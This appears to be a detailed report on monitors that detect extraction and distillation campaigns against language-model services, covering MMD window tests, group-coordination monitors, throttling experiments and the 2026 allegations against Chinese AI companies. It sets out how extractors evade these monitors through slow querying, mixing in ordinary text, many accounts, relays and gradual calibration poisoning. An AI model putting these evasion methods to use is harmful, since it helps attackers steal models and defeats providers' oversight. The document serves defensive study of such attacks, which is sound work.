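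The monitor first converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the window's embeddings with those of earlier normal queries, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which VarDetect also uses. For a batch $X$ of $m$ embeddings and a batch $Y$ of $n$ embeddings, the estimate of its square is

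$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two embeddings are, from 1 for identical embeddings down towards 0 as they move apart. The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the last is twice the average similarity between the batches. If both batches come from the same distribution, these averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the batches differ, queries resemble their own batch more than the other one and the result is positive.

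Liu and colleagues set the threshold without examples of attacks. They drew 1,000 pairs of batches from normal queries, computed the statistic for each pair and took the value that 95% of the pairs stayed below. The false-alarm rate in the tests was only 0.3%, not the 5% this would suggest. The main reason is that the threshold comes from comparisons of single batches, while a new window's score is averaged over 20 batches of normal queries and so varies less by chance. With one batch instead of 20, the rate was 5.3%.

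The test data consisted of fourteen pairs of datasets, each with one set of attack queries and one set of normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods. Liu's team also adapted PRADA and SEAT to text by applying their scores to the same embeddings and windows. The results, averaged over all fourteen pairs, were:

| Detector | Normal windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack queries | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
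|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

MMD did better than both older methods at low shares and raised far fewer false alarms. The Mahalanobis distance, a rival method that measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, caught more than MMD at the 5% share. It detected 70.5% of those windows but also flagged 14.2% of normal ones.

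The adapted versions probably make PRADA and SEAT look better than they are. With their original rules, neither did noticeably better than flagging users at random. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users, and SEAT flagged 15.0% and 14.3%. Both methods look for one particular irregularity, but attack queries in text can be either more or less alike than normal ones, so the adapted versions flag deviations in either direction. Without that change, SEAT's average detection rate would have been less than half as high.

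The false-alarm rate of 0.3% applies to each window. A service that receives 15 million queries a day fills 10,000 windows of 1,500 queries, so it would get about 30 false alarms a day. MMD flags the window as a whole, so after a true alarm investigators still have to find the attack queries. If 5% of the window's queries are attack queries, they have to find 75 among 1,500, possibly from many accounts.

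### How patience lowers the attacker's share

These windows contain a fixed number of queries, however long the queries take to arrive. If a monitor watches one account, an extractor who sends the same queries at a tenth of the speed fills the same window with the same queries. The alarm comes later, but the extractor has learned no more by then. To lower the share of attack queries, the extractor has to send and pay for harmless queries from that account too.

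Patience has a more direct effect when the monitor watches the whole service. Other customers keep sending queries, so an extractor who halves its query rate also cuts its share of each window by about half, though the extraction takes longer. Laboratory tests that mix attack queries into normal ones at a 5% or 10% share therefore imitate the effect of a slow campaign on a pooled stream. Spreading the queries over many accounts does not lower the share further, because the pooled window includes them all.

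The formula shows how quickly dilution weakens the evidence. MMD measures the distance between the averages of two batches, after a transformation that depends on $k$. If a share $\rho$ of a window consists of attack queries, its average moves only that fraction of the way from normal traffic towards a pure attack. The squared distance is therefore, on average,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{mixed}} = \rho^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2_{\text{pure}}$$

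When attack queries make up 10% of the traffic, the signal is 1% as strong as in a pure attack, and at 5% it is 0.25% as strong. Perfect detection of pure attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a monitor can detect slow ones.

A longer window partly makes up for a low share of attack queries. To detect half the share equally well, the developer needs a window about four times as long, as with the averages of upload volumes. Liu and colleagues varied the window length on five of the fourteen pairs. When 10% of the queries were attack queries, MMD caught 4.8% of 100-query windows and 93.6% of 1,500-query windows. At a 5% share, it caught 1.2% and 74.4%. This makes VarDetect's failure at 5% less surprising, since it looks at only 100 queries at a time.

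Real campaigns may make up a much smaller share of a large provider's traffic. In the earlier example of 50 colluding accounts among 100,000, the share would be 0.05% if all accounts were equally active, one hundredth of the smallest share Liu's team tested. A developer can raise the share by splitting the traffic into smaller streams, for instance by type of customer. This works only if the split keeps most of the extractor's queries together, which is hard without some idea of which accounts are colluding.

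### Attackers who adapt, and a reference that contains attacks

Liu and colleagues also simulated an extractor who knows about MMD and chooses queries that resemble normal traffic. They tested this only on the extraction of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When 5% of the queries were attack queries, detection fell from 84% to 78% with one method and 70% with another. At shares of 10% and above, MMD still flagged every window.

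The evasion also lowered the stolen model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Since guessing would get about half the answers right, the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. This is evidence that imitating normal customers makes a stolen model less accurate, but it comes from one small task and two evasion methods. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attacker might evade detection while losing less accuracy. An attacker whose useful queries already look like normal traffic might lose almost none.

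MMD assumes that its reference, the earlier queries that define normal traffic, contains no attacks. In the other test, which examined calibration poisoning, Liu's team added attack queries to the reference and set the threshold again. A little contamination barely affected the false-alarm rate or the detection of windows with larger shares of attack queries, but it cut detection by about half when the share was 5%. Heavy contamination broke the monitor, which in the worst case flagged 94% of normal windows and missed every window whose share of attack queries matched the contamination.

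Both failures occur because MMD measures distance from the reference. Once the reference includes attacks, clean traffic looks abnormal and traffic with a similar mixture looks normal. A developer would probably notice if nearly every window set off an alarm. But if a campaign remains a steady share of traffic after entering the reference, the monitor may raise no alarms, so a lack of alarms does not show that the reference is clean.

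Liu and colleagues recommend building the reference from trusted data and controlling later updates. This protects the reference but makes it harder to keep current as usage changes.

### Did the monitor detect extraction or a change of topic?

In every pair, the attack queries and the normal queries came from different sources or had a different form. Twelve of the fourteen pairs used attack queries derived from Wikipedia text, and the normal queries included film reviews, news items and posts from a hate-speech dataset. A monitor can tell Wikipedia text from film reviews without detecting anything specific to extraction. The results for individual pairs suggest that such differences matter a great deal:

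| Attack queries | Normal queries | Detected at 5% attack queries | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text derived from Wikipedia | Film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 100% |
| Reading questions inside a fixed template | The same kind of questions without the template | 100% | 100% |
| Generated medical questions | Medical questions from real chats | 46.7% | 100% |
| Text derived from Wikipedia | News items | 28.0% | 99.3% |
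| Wikipedia sentences | Reading questions (SQuAD) | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 4.0% | 51.3% |

The average of 59.0% at the 5% share therefore combines cases where detection was perfect with cases where it almost never happened. The last two rows are the most worrying for a developer. For the two sets of normal questions in those rows, detection at the 5% share was 86.0% and 90.7% when the attacks were made of random words, but 4.0% for both when the attacks used natural Wikipedia sentences.

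MMD can detect differences between queries on the same subject. In the second row, both sides use reading questions from the same dataset, so MMD probably responded to the template. In the third row, both sides are about medicine, and MMD still caught every window at a 10% share. These results do not show that MMD would distinguish extraction from an honest company sending thousands of medical questions through its own template, because none of the normal datasets represented such a customer.

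The normal data also lacked the variety of a real service. Only the medical pair used queries that people had sent to a chatbot. The other thirteen pairs used research datasets, each with a single type of text. A general-purpose language model receives a mixture of film reviews, news, code and reading questions. A set of Wikipedia sentences would probably stand out less in that mixture than among film reviews alone.

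The windows of normal queries were random samples from the same dataset as the reference, so they lacked the changes in traffic that school holidays, product launches or new customers cause. The 0.3% false-alarm rate is therefore a best case. Khilar later ran the test on real chat traffic, with thresholds meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate. The actual rate was 11.6%, and detection was lower.

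## Tests against campaigns spread over many accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that distillers had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A monitor that checks accounts one at a time would treat these as 24,000 separate customers, and a monitor that pools the whole service might detect only a slight change in what people ask about. Developers can also look for groups of accounts whose queries are related. Khilar's October 2026 study of distributed extraction tested this approach in detail on real chat traffic.

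### A simulated campaign in real traffic

The study assumes that the developer has tried and failed to link the accounts through payment details, network addresses and devices. The only evidence left is the content of each account's queries. Each week the developer checks whether some group of accounts is working together to extract the model, and accepts a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks.

The traffic came from WildChat, a public log of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. The log does not name its users, so Khilar treated each internet address as an account, which merges people who share an address. Khilar then added 50 colluding accounts to this traffic. Each sent about as many queries as a typical user that week, for a total of about 1,640, so counting queries per account would not have singled out any of them. Khilar counted a detection only if the monitor raised an alarm when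 the colluders were present and did not when they were absent.

Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of traffic. A design adjusted repeatedly on the same weeks will look better on those weeks than on new ones, so Khilar then froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had influenced no design choice. Khilar also wrote down predictions before each experiment, 184 in all. Of these, 75 held, 30 held in part, 74 failed and 5 proved untestable. No outside party recorded when Khilar made the predictions, but the 74 failures suggest that the list was not edited afterwards to look better.

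### Why ordinary users set the limit

A monitor that searches for related accounts will always find some. Students with the same homework ask about the same problems, and a company's software may send one template from several accounts. Such similarity among ordinary users' queries, or benign coordination, makes unrelated accounts look as if they act together. To keep false alarms rare, the developer has to set the threshold above nearly all of these harmless groups, so the monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than they do.

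Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. If $\psi(G)$ is the score that a monitor gives to a group of accounts $G$, the barrier for a service with $A$ accounts is

$$B_\alpha(A) = \inf\left\{\tau : \Pr\nolimits_0\left(\max_{G}\psi(G) \le \tau\right) \ge 1-\alpha\right\}$$

The maximum covers all groups of ordinary users in a week, $\Pr_0$ is the probability when no campaign is running, and $\alpha$ is the share of weeks in which the developer tolerates a false alarm. The barrier is the lowest threshold that the most distinctive honest group stays under in all but a share $\alpha$ of weeks. Khilar admits that this nearly restates what a threshold is. The definition is useful in practice because a developer can measure the barrier on honest traffic alone.

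In a simulation with artificial users of an image classifier, the monitor caught every campaign when there were 100 accounts and honest users behaved independently. It caught none when the simulation added about one tight group of ten honest accounts per window, because that group's queries were several times as concentrated as the campaign's.

No query monitor can reliably catch a campaign that behaves exactly as some groups of honest accounts do. Suppose such an honest group appears in a share $\pi$ of weeks. It sets off every alarm that the campaign would, so a test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ can catch the campaign in at most a share $\alpha/\pi$ of weeks. If the tolerated rate is 1% and the honest group appears in one week out of twenty, the limit is 20%. Relay campaigns, which forward real users' requests, may come close to this case, but Khilar did not simulate any.

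The degree of coordination among ordinary users also varies over time. Khilar compared real weeks with versions in which the same queries were shuffled among the accounts, which destroys any link between particular users. The strongest pattern shared by several accounts was 1.14 times as strong in the real data as in the shuffled versions for the development weeks, and 2.22 times as strong for the later weeks. If one public log can change this much within about a year, a developer has little reason to assume that its own customers resemble WildChat's. Khilar's first recommendation to providers is to measure the ratio on their own traffic.

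### How the monitor finds accounts that move together

The monitor works through one week of traffic in five steps:

1. It converts each query into an embedding and combines an account's embeddings into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that shows which subjects the account keeps returning to.
2. It subtracts the fingerprint that the same number of queries would have produced if they were random draws from the previous four weeks of traffic. It also rescales the result, so that an interest in popular subjects does not count as unusual. What remains is the account's deviation, $y_a$.
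3. It compares the deviations of every pair of accounts. Among independent accounts the similarities are small and patternless. Accounts that share a task deviate in the same direction, and the monitor picks out the accounts that contribute most to the strongest common direction.
4. It scores this group by how concentrated its combined queries are on a broad subject, relative to how many near-duplicates they contain.
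5. It compares the score with those of the most suspicious groups in earlier weeks, and raises an alarm if the new one is higher than about 99% of them.

The comparison in the last step uses whole past weeks to keep together the homework groups and company templates that the monitor must not flag. Artificial normal weeks, commonly made as a shortcut by mixing accounts from different weeks, break up these groups and templates. Thresholds set on them look fine in development but then produce constant false alarms.

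The third step of this plain version of the monitor gives more weight to accounts with large deviations, so one honest user who asks only about chemistry can dominate the result. Colluders can also shrink their deviations by mixing ordinary text into their queries. In the development weeks, this cut the plain monitor's detection rate from 85% to between 21% and 24%.

Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, compares only the directions of the deviations. After subtracting the week's average deviation, the similarity between two different accounts $a$ and $b$ becomes

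$$R_{ab} = \frac{y_a \cdot y_b}{\|y_a\|\,\|y_b\|}$$

and the monitor sets each account's similarity with itself to zero. The division removes the size of both deviations. An account that spends half its queries on ordinary chat deviates less from normal traffic than one that spends them all on mathematics, but it still deviates towards mathematics. Fifty such accounts therefore remain visible as a group.

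A third version, the multi-group monitor, also uses hollowing. It examines up to 20 suspicious groups a week instead of one, in case an honest group stands out more than the campaign.

### Results on the untouched weeks

These results come from the single run on the 17 later weeks. The simple campaign sent problems from a public collection of generated math questions, and the mixed campaign added an equal amount of ordinary text.

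| Accounts judged together | Traffic | Plain | Hollowed | Multi-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64–252 | No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 64–252 | Simple campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| 64–252 | Mixed campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 64–252 | Campaign designed to be least detectable | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 260–469 | No campaign (false alarms) | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 260–469 | Simple campaign | 90% | 100% | 100% |
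| 260–469 | Mixed campaign | 0% | 96% | 0% |

Judging accounts in groups made a very large difference, since monitors that judged each account separately had caught at most 1% of campaigns in the development weeks. Only the hollowed monitor still caught mixed campaigns. Its catch rate of 57% fell to 50% when Khilar repeated the test with other random draws, and rose to 89% with a different program for computing the embeddings. The two programs are closely related, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

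The false-alarm rates are imprecise because only two or three of the 17 weeks had any false alarms, and Khilar advises developers to expect about twice the rate they aim for. Benign coordination rose between the two periods, but the hollowed monitor caught slightly more mixed campaigns in the later weeks, while the share caught by the plain monitor fell from 21% to zero. The coordination ratio alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a given monitor will do.

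When the plain monitor fired in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluders. Banning the flagged accounts would have left most of the campaign's accounts active.

Khilar also ran Liu and colleagues' MMD test on the development weeks. It caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns and 32% of the programming campaigns, while the plain monitor caught 93% and 62%. The colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts, and MMD had been nearly perfect at that level in its original tests. However, the campaign's share of the queries was probably smaller than its share of the accounts, because some honest users sent many queries.

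MMD also had a much higher false alarm rate than the plain monitor (11.6% versus 0.7%), because the subjects and the number of active users in WildChat change from week to week, and the MMD score changes with them. The plain monitor's score compares two measurements of the same group, so most of these changes cancel out.

MMD still caught fewer campaigns than the plain monitor when both had the same false alarm rate. Khilar chose thresholds in hindsight so that each method had exactly 1% false alarms, which no developer could do in advance. At those thresholds, MMD caught 58% of the mathematics campaigns and the plain monitor caught 80%. For mixed campaigns, the figures were 7% and 24%.

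### Honest customers who look like extractors

Companies often test language models on public question sets before choosing one. Khilar simulated customers running such a test from several accounts with GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. On the untouched weeks, a test from ten accounts set off the plain monitor in 87% of cases, the hollowed monitor in all of them and the multi-group monitor in 97%. With three accounts, the hollowed monitor's rate fell to 34%, but the other two stayed near 90%. Real extraction set off the monitors at about the same rates.

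The 2% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to traffic like WildChat's, which comes from people chatting. A developer with many business customers would see many more alarms. Evaluations that covered a wide range of subjects set off the plain monitor only 2% to 7% of the time in the development weeks.

Khilar designed the group score to recognise generated training data, on the theory that such data concentrates on one subject but contains few duplicates. The experiments contradicted this theory, because the monitor caught campaigns made of questions written by people more often (94%) than campaigns made of generated ones (79%). The monitor detects groups of accounts that ask about a subject ordinary users seldom raise, whatever their reason for asking.

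The same property makes it miss nearly all broad campaigns. The plain monitor caught only 1% of campaigns that used a generated dataset covering many kinds of task. An extractor who targets many of the model's abilities may be harder to detect than one who targets only its mathematics. Even a correct alarm can only identify accounts for the developer to investigate, and Khilar recommends that a person review each one before the developer acts on it.

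### When colluders are rare

Colluders would make up a far smaller share of accounts at a large company than in these test populations. Khilar also tested shares of 0.4% to 2.5% and found no detector that caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms low.

To find out why, Khilar kept the campaign the same and added more and more honest accounts from other weeks, again with thresholds chosen in hindsight:

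| Total accounts | Colluders' share | Caught by the plain monitor | Colluders' own score above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows how the monitor would perform if it were given the right 50 accounts to score. The campaign remained distinctive enough to detect at every population size, but the monitor no longer picked the right accounts, because honest groups stood out more in its search. The multi-group monitor largely solved this, catching at least 93% of simple campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but that result, too, needed thresholds chosen in hindsight. With thresholds a developer could set in advance, its false-alarm rate in large populations was at best 5%, and it then caught no more than a tenth of the mixed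 campaigns.

Dividing the customers into smaller populations does not solve the problem. Khilar ran 352 tests on populations split so that each part contained a single colluder, and every detector failed in all of them. The study also left out the least active accounts, where a patient adversary would most likely be.

Detection works much better once the developer has identified part of a campaign by other means, such as a shared payment card. Khilar started with 30% of the colluding accounts, added the accounts whose deviations were most similar to theirs, and recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The test assumed that the developer knew how many accounts to look for, but a real developer would have to estimate that number.

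In November 2026 Khilar published a second method of finding a campaign's other accounts from known ones, using only when requests start and finish. A campaign's software usually waits for an answer on one account before sending the next request on another, so the accounts tend to take turns. Starting from a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest within 20 minutes. For the easier kinds of campaign software, it ranked a random campaign account above a random unrelated one at least 92% of the time. For the harder kinds, it did so between 64% and 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

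The timing method ranked the accounts of a simulated honest company just as well, because when a company spreads its work over several accounts, they take turns in the same way. Khilar also proves that for some ways of dividing work between accounts, no timing test can tell the accounts from those of independent honest customers. A slow campaign gives the developer fewer turns to observe per hour, so it would probably take much longer than 20 minutes to expand.

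A developer's full set of defences may do better than these tests suggest. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

### Calibration poisoning

All of these group monitors keep relearning what is normal from recent traffic, which exposes them to calibration poisoning. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew gradually during the weeks the monitors were learning from, and then measured how often they caught it at full size. The comparison is with the same campaign starting abruptly, on the untouched weeks:

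| Monitor | Caught after an abrupt start | Caught after gradual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hollowed | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-group | 89% | 0% |
| Plain, thresholds from all past weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Plain, thresholds from recent weeks | 79% | 32% |

The growing campaign weakens the monitor in two ways. Its queries become part of the recent traffic that the monitor uses as a baseline, so the campaign's subject starts to look popular and the colluders deviate less from the baseline. The scores from its early weeks also join the past scores that the monitor uses to set its threshold, which raises the threshold.

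A longer history does not dilute the second effect, because the monitor sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of past scores. The highest 1% of scores therefore determine the threshold, and a few corrupted weeks can make up that 1%. Khilar had predicted a much smaller loss and now considers poisoning the most serious threat to every detector in the study.

Khilar traces the attack to "boiling-frog" attacks on network monitors, which Rubinstein and colleagues described in 2009. It suits a patient adversary better than any other evasion in the study, since the attacker gives up only time.

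Khilar recommends that developers keep frozen copies of the reference traffic and past scores alongside the continuously updated ones, and audit how the thresholds drift. Nobody has tested this combination, and the closest experiments had discouraging results. In the development weeks, using a frozen reference raised detection of a gradually growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but with 5.2% false alarms. A test for a widening gap between scores against a frozen reference and scores against a recent one caught 3% of such campaigns.

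A frozen copy also becomes outdated. When Khilar set thresholds only once, using early weeks, they triggered alarms in 12% of later normal weeks instead of the intended 1%. An audit would have to distinguish this ordinary drift from a campaign, and people would have to investigate a rising threshold even when no alarm had sounded.

### What hiding costs the extractor

Escaping detection is of little use to an adversary who learns little, so Khilar measured how much a small student model, SmolLM2-360M, could learn from each campaign. Khilar trained the model on the questions and answers the campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 GSM8K problems. The model solved 3.5% of the problems before training, and its score rose by 10.4 percentage points after training on 3,000 queries from the simple campaign.

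Campaigns of the same size that evaded every detector raised the score by 1.1 to 4.4 points, at most 42% of the simple campaign's gain. In one case a larger campaign of 10,000 queries did no better, because the simulated attacker had run out of queries that were both useful and inconspicuous. Relay campaigns would not face this shortage, since real users keep supplying new requests.

Mixing in ordinary text removed less of the gain: 48% at 1,000 queries and 24% at 10,000. The ordinary text taught the student nothing, so the student learned about as much from a mixed campaign as from a simple one half the size. A patient adversary can make up for that by continuing for longer, unless the monitor catches the mixture, as the hollowed monitor often does.

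These figures come from only one student model with 360 million parameters, one benchmark and two training runs for each condition. The answers used for training came from datasets and old chat logs instead of a live model. The undetected campaigns helped the student solve between 4 and 18 more problems out of 400. Khilar also notes that the simulated attacker had modest tools, and a better-equipped one might give up less to avoid detection.

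The result reverses when the student already has the skill. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from only 100 mathematics queries and no more from 900, probably because it only needed to learn the expected form of the answer. Campaigns with inconspicuous queries did just as well. Companies that distil a frontier model usually have capable models of their own, which probably already have some of the skills they want to copy but lack others.

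The monitor reports once a week, and by its first report even the simple campaign had collected enough data for a gain of 8.8 points, more than half of what 10,000 queries would have brought. This proportion doesn't apply to real campaigns, which are far larger and pursue harder skills. But a weekly check comes too late for any skill that a student model can learn from a week of queries.

### Adding up evidence over weeks

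Several months of scores can reveal a campaign that stays just below the threshold every week. As in Lorden's formula, the best test's detection delay is inversely proportional to the KL divergence between the weekly scores with and without the campaign. Halving the divergence doubles the delay, but the test eventually detects the campaign as long as some difference remains. Against an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch, the number of extra useful queries would follow the same square-root law as hidden messages.

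Khilar put this into practice with a test that keeps a running total. Each week, the test ranks the new score among 320 scores from past traffic without a campaign. It multiplies the total by a number above 1 if the rank is high and below 1 if it is low, and raises an alarm if the total reaches 100. As long as normal weeks resemble past ones, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the test runs. Raising an alarm in any week above the usual threshold has no such limit, and in the untouched weeks it produced at least one false alarm in a quarter of the 16-week periods without a campaign.

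The guarantee slows detection. A week whose score exceeds all 320 past scores multiplies the total by about 9.4. Two such weeks bring it to 89, just short of the threshold, so the test takes three weeks to catch even the most blatant campaign. When Khilar combined the plain and multi-group monitors with this test, both caught the simple campaign in about three weeks. The plain monitor did not catch mixed campaigns within 16 weeks, and the multi-group monitor caught them in only a quarter of runs.

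Khilar never combined the running total with the hollowed monitor, and calls that result the most important number the study did not measure. The combination might work well, because the hollowed monitor scored the least detectable campaign higher than a normal window 97% of the time, even though the score rarely crossed the threshold. But randomly chosen real queries also scored higher than normal windows 88% of the time, which suggests that part of the signal comes from how Khilar assembled the simulated accounts. Calibration poisoning would probably weaken the running total too, because the test takes its ranks from the same history.

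### Randomised throttling

A developer can run an experiment instead of relying on history. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether other accounts take over its work. If they do so only in those weeks, the two sets of accounts are connected.

Let $Z$ be the schedule of throttled weeks, $Y_B$ the traffic of the watched accounts $B$, and $V$ a measure of how much more they do when the suspicious group is slowed. The developer computes how often a schedule $Z'$, drawn at random in the same way, would have given a result at least as large:

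$$p = \Pr\nolimits_{Z'}\left\{V(Z',Y_B) \ge V(Z,Y_B)\right\}$$

With twelve weeks, there are 4,094 possible schedules that contain at least one week of each kind. If the watched accounts are unrelated to the throttled ones, their traffic would have been the same under any schedule, and a very small $p$ can arise only by chance. The test remains valid however much normal traffic drifts, and an adversary cannot poison it because the developer draws the schedule in secret. In 120 simulated runs with unrelated accounts, the test gave one false positive at the 1% level.

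The simulated campaigns that moved their work to other accounts set off the test every time, and those that did not lost 40% of their output. A campaign is therefore either detected or loses a good part of its queries, at least if the developer has first flagged enough of it.

However, the twelve weeks are a long time in the life of a frontier model. Honest teams also move work between accounts when one slows down, and a simulated team of 20 accounts that did this set off the test in 82% to 98% of runs. Khilar points out that only a provider can find out how often its honest customers do this. The monitor that selects the suspicious group also makes mistakes, so the developer would slow down between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected.

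A provider can also use randomness to make extra accounts less useful to an extractor without detecting anyone. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the same random numbers to answer similar questions from different accounts, so the data pooled from many accounts is less varied than it would otherwise be. Each account still receives answers as good and as varied as before. To compensate, an extractor has to send more queries from each account, which either raises the rate that a per-account monitor measures or makes the campaign take much longer.

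## What the reported distillation campaigns show

Khilar had to simulate extraction campaigns because only the AI companies hold the logs of real ones. Nearly everything the public knows about real campaigns comes from disclosures that those companies and the US government made in 2026. These disclosures are allegations that outsiders cannot check, because the accusers have published counts and descriptions but not the underlying logs.

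### The accusers and the accused

Google and OpenAI both made accusations on 12 February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy abilities of Google's Gemini models. It details one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but doesn't name who was behind it. In a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of continuing to take material from ChatGPT over the previous year, according to FDD's policy brief *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

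Anthropic followed on 23 February, accusing DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running distillation campaigns that together used about 24,000 accounts for 16 million exchanges (an exchange is one request and its answer). Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. It attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude models between May and July to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. It also accuses Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and, again, MiniMax.

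The US government first raised the matter publicly in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection. The most detailed official text is an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, which two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued with the FBI on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the claim about government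 awareness is an inference and that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction.

Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The embassy had called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

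The companies making these accusations have reasons to make the threat look large. Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's report a self-assessment in which the company appears as both victim and hero.

Some details in the advisory are also wrong or badly worded. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. They also accuse Moonshot of taking significant data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's report, published two days later, mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, and the company responsible was apparently Zhipu. Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies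 agree on the main point, that Chinese AI companies distil American models through disguised access, though the agencies probably relied in part on data from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Exchanges per account

Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts on the Alibaba campaign's peak day. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

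Three other cases fall in between. One is an earlier count of Alibaba's activity, covering 22 April to 5 June, from a letter Anthropic sent to the leaders of the Senate banking committee on 10 June. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) gives the figures.

| Alleged campaign against Claude | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
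|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, as counted in June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

These averages may hide large differences between accounts. The Zhipu figure also assumes that the 273 accounts carried all the exchanges Anthropic counted. If some of Moonshot's accounts worked for only part of the ten days, they sent more than six requests on the days they were active. But Moonshot's accounts averaged only about 56 requests each over the whole period.

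A per-account rate threshold could therefore have flagged the Alibaba accounts at their peak, but not the typical Moonshot account. Khilar's simulated colluders, which matched the volume of a typical chat user, sent about five queries a day. A threshold low enough to flag accounts sending six queries a day would flag a large share of active customers.

Even an account with 850 exchanges a day may not be extracting the model. A coding agent makes a new request for each step of its work and can make hundreds in a day, and a company with a product built on the model may send far more. A threshold at that level flags accounts for the developer to examine, but many of them are legitimate.

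It still makes large campaigns harder to run. At six exchanges per account, 3 million exchanges a day would take about 500,000 accounts, 25 times the 20,000 in the network Anthropic described in February. Each additional account costs money and gives the developer another chance to spot a reused payment card or network address.

### What gave the campaigns away

Anthropic has published more about how it identified the company behind each campaign than about what first drew its attention. An account may look suspicious long before anyone knows who runs it. Much of the identifying evidence is metadata, the information that accompanies a request, such as the address it came from.

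| Alleged campaign | Evidence that the accuser describes | Would volume per account have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek against Claude (February report) | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; metadata that led to individual researchers | Probably not |
| Moonshot against Claude (February report) | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | Perhaps, since only hundreds of accounts sent 3.4 million exchanges |
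| MiniMax against Claude (February report) | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's product plans | Unknown, without a count of accounts |
| Alibaba against Claude (September report) | The same fixed text in every request; large pools of fraudulent accounts | Probably, at the peak |
| Zhipu against Claude (September report) | Rotation through a small set of accounts; a repetitive processing task | Perhaps |
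| Xiaomi against Claude (September report) | Saved customer conversations sent through proxy services | Probably not |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude (September report) | A proxy network, with most accounts apparently in Singapore and Japan | No |
| Unnamed party against Gemini | A common instruction and a wide range of questions, in over 100,000 prompts | Unknown |
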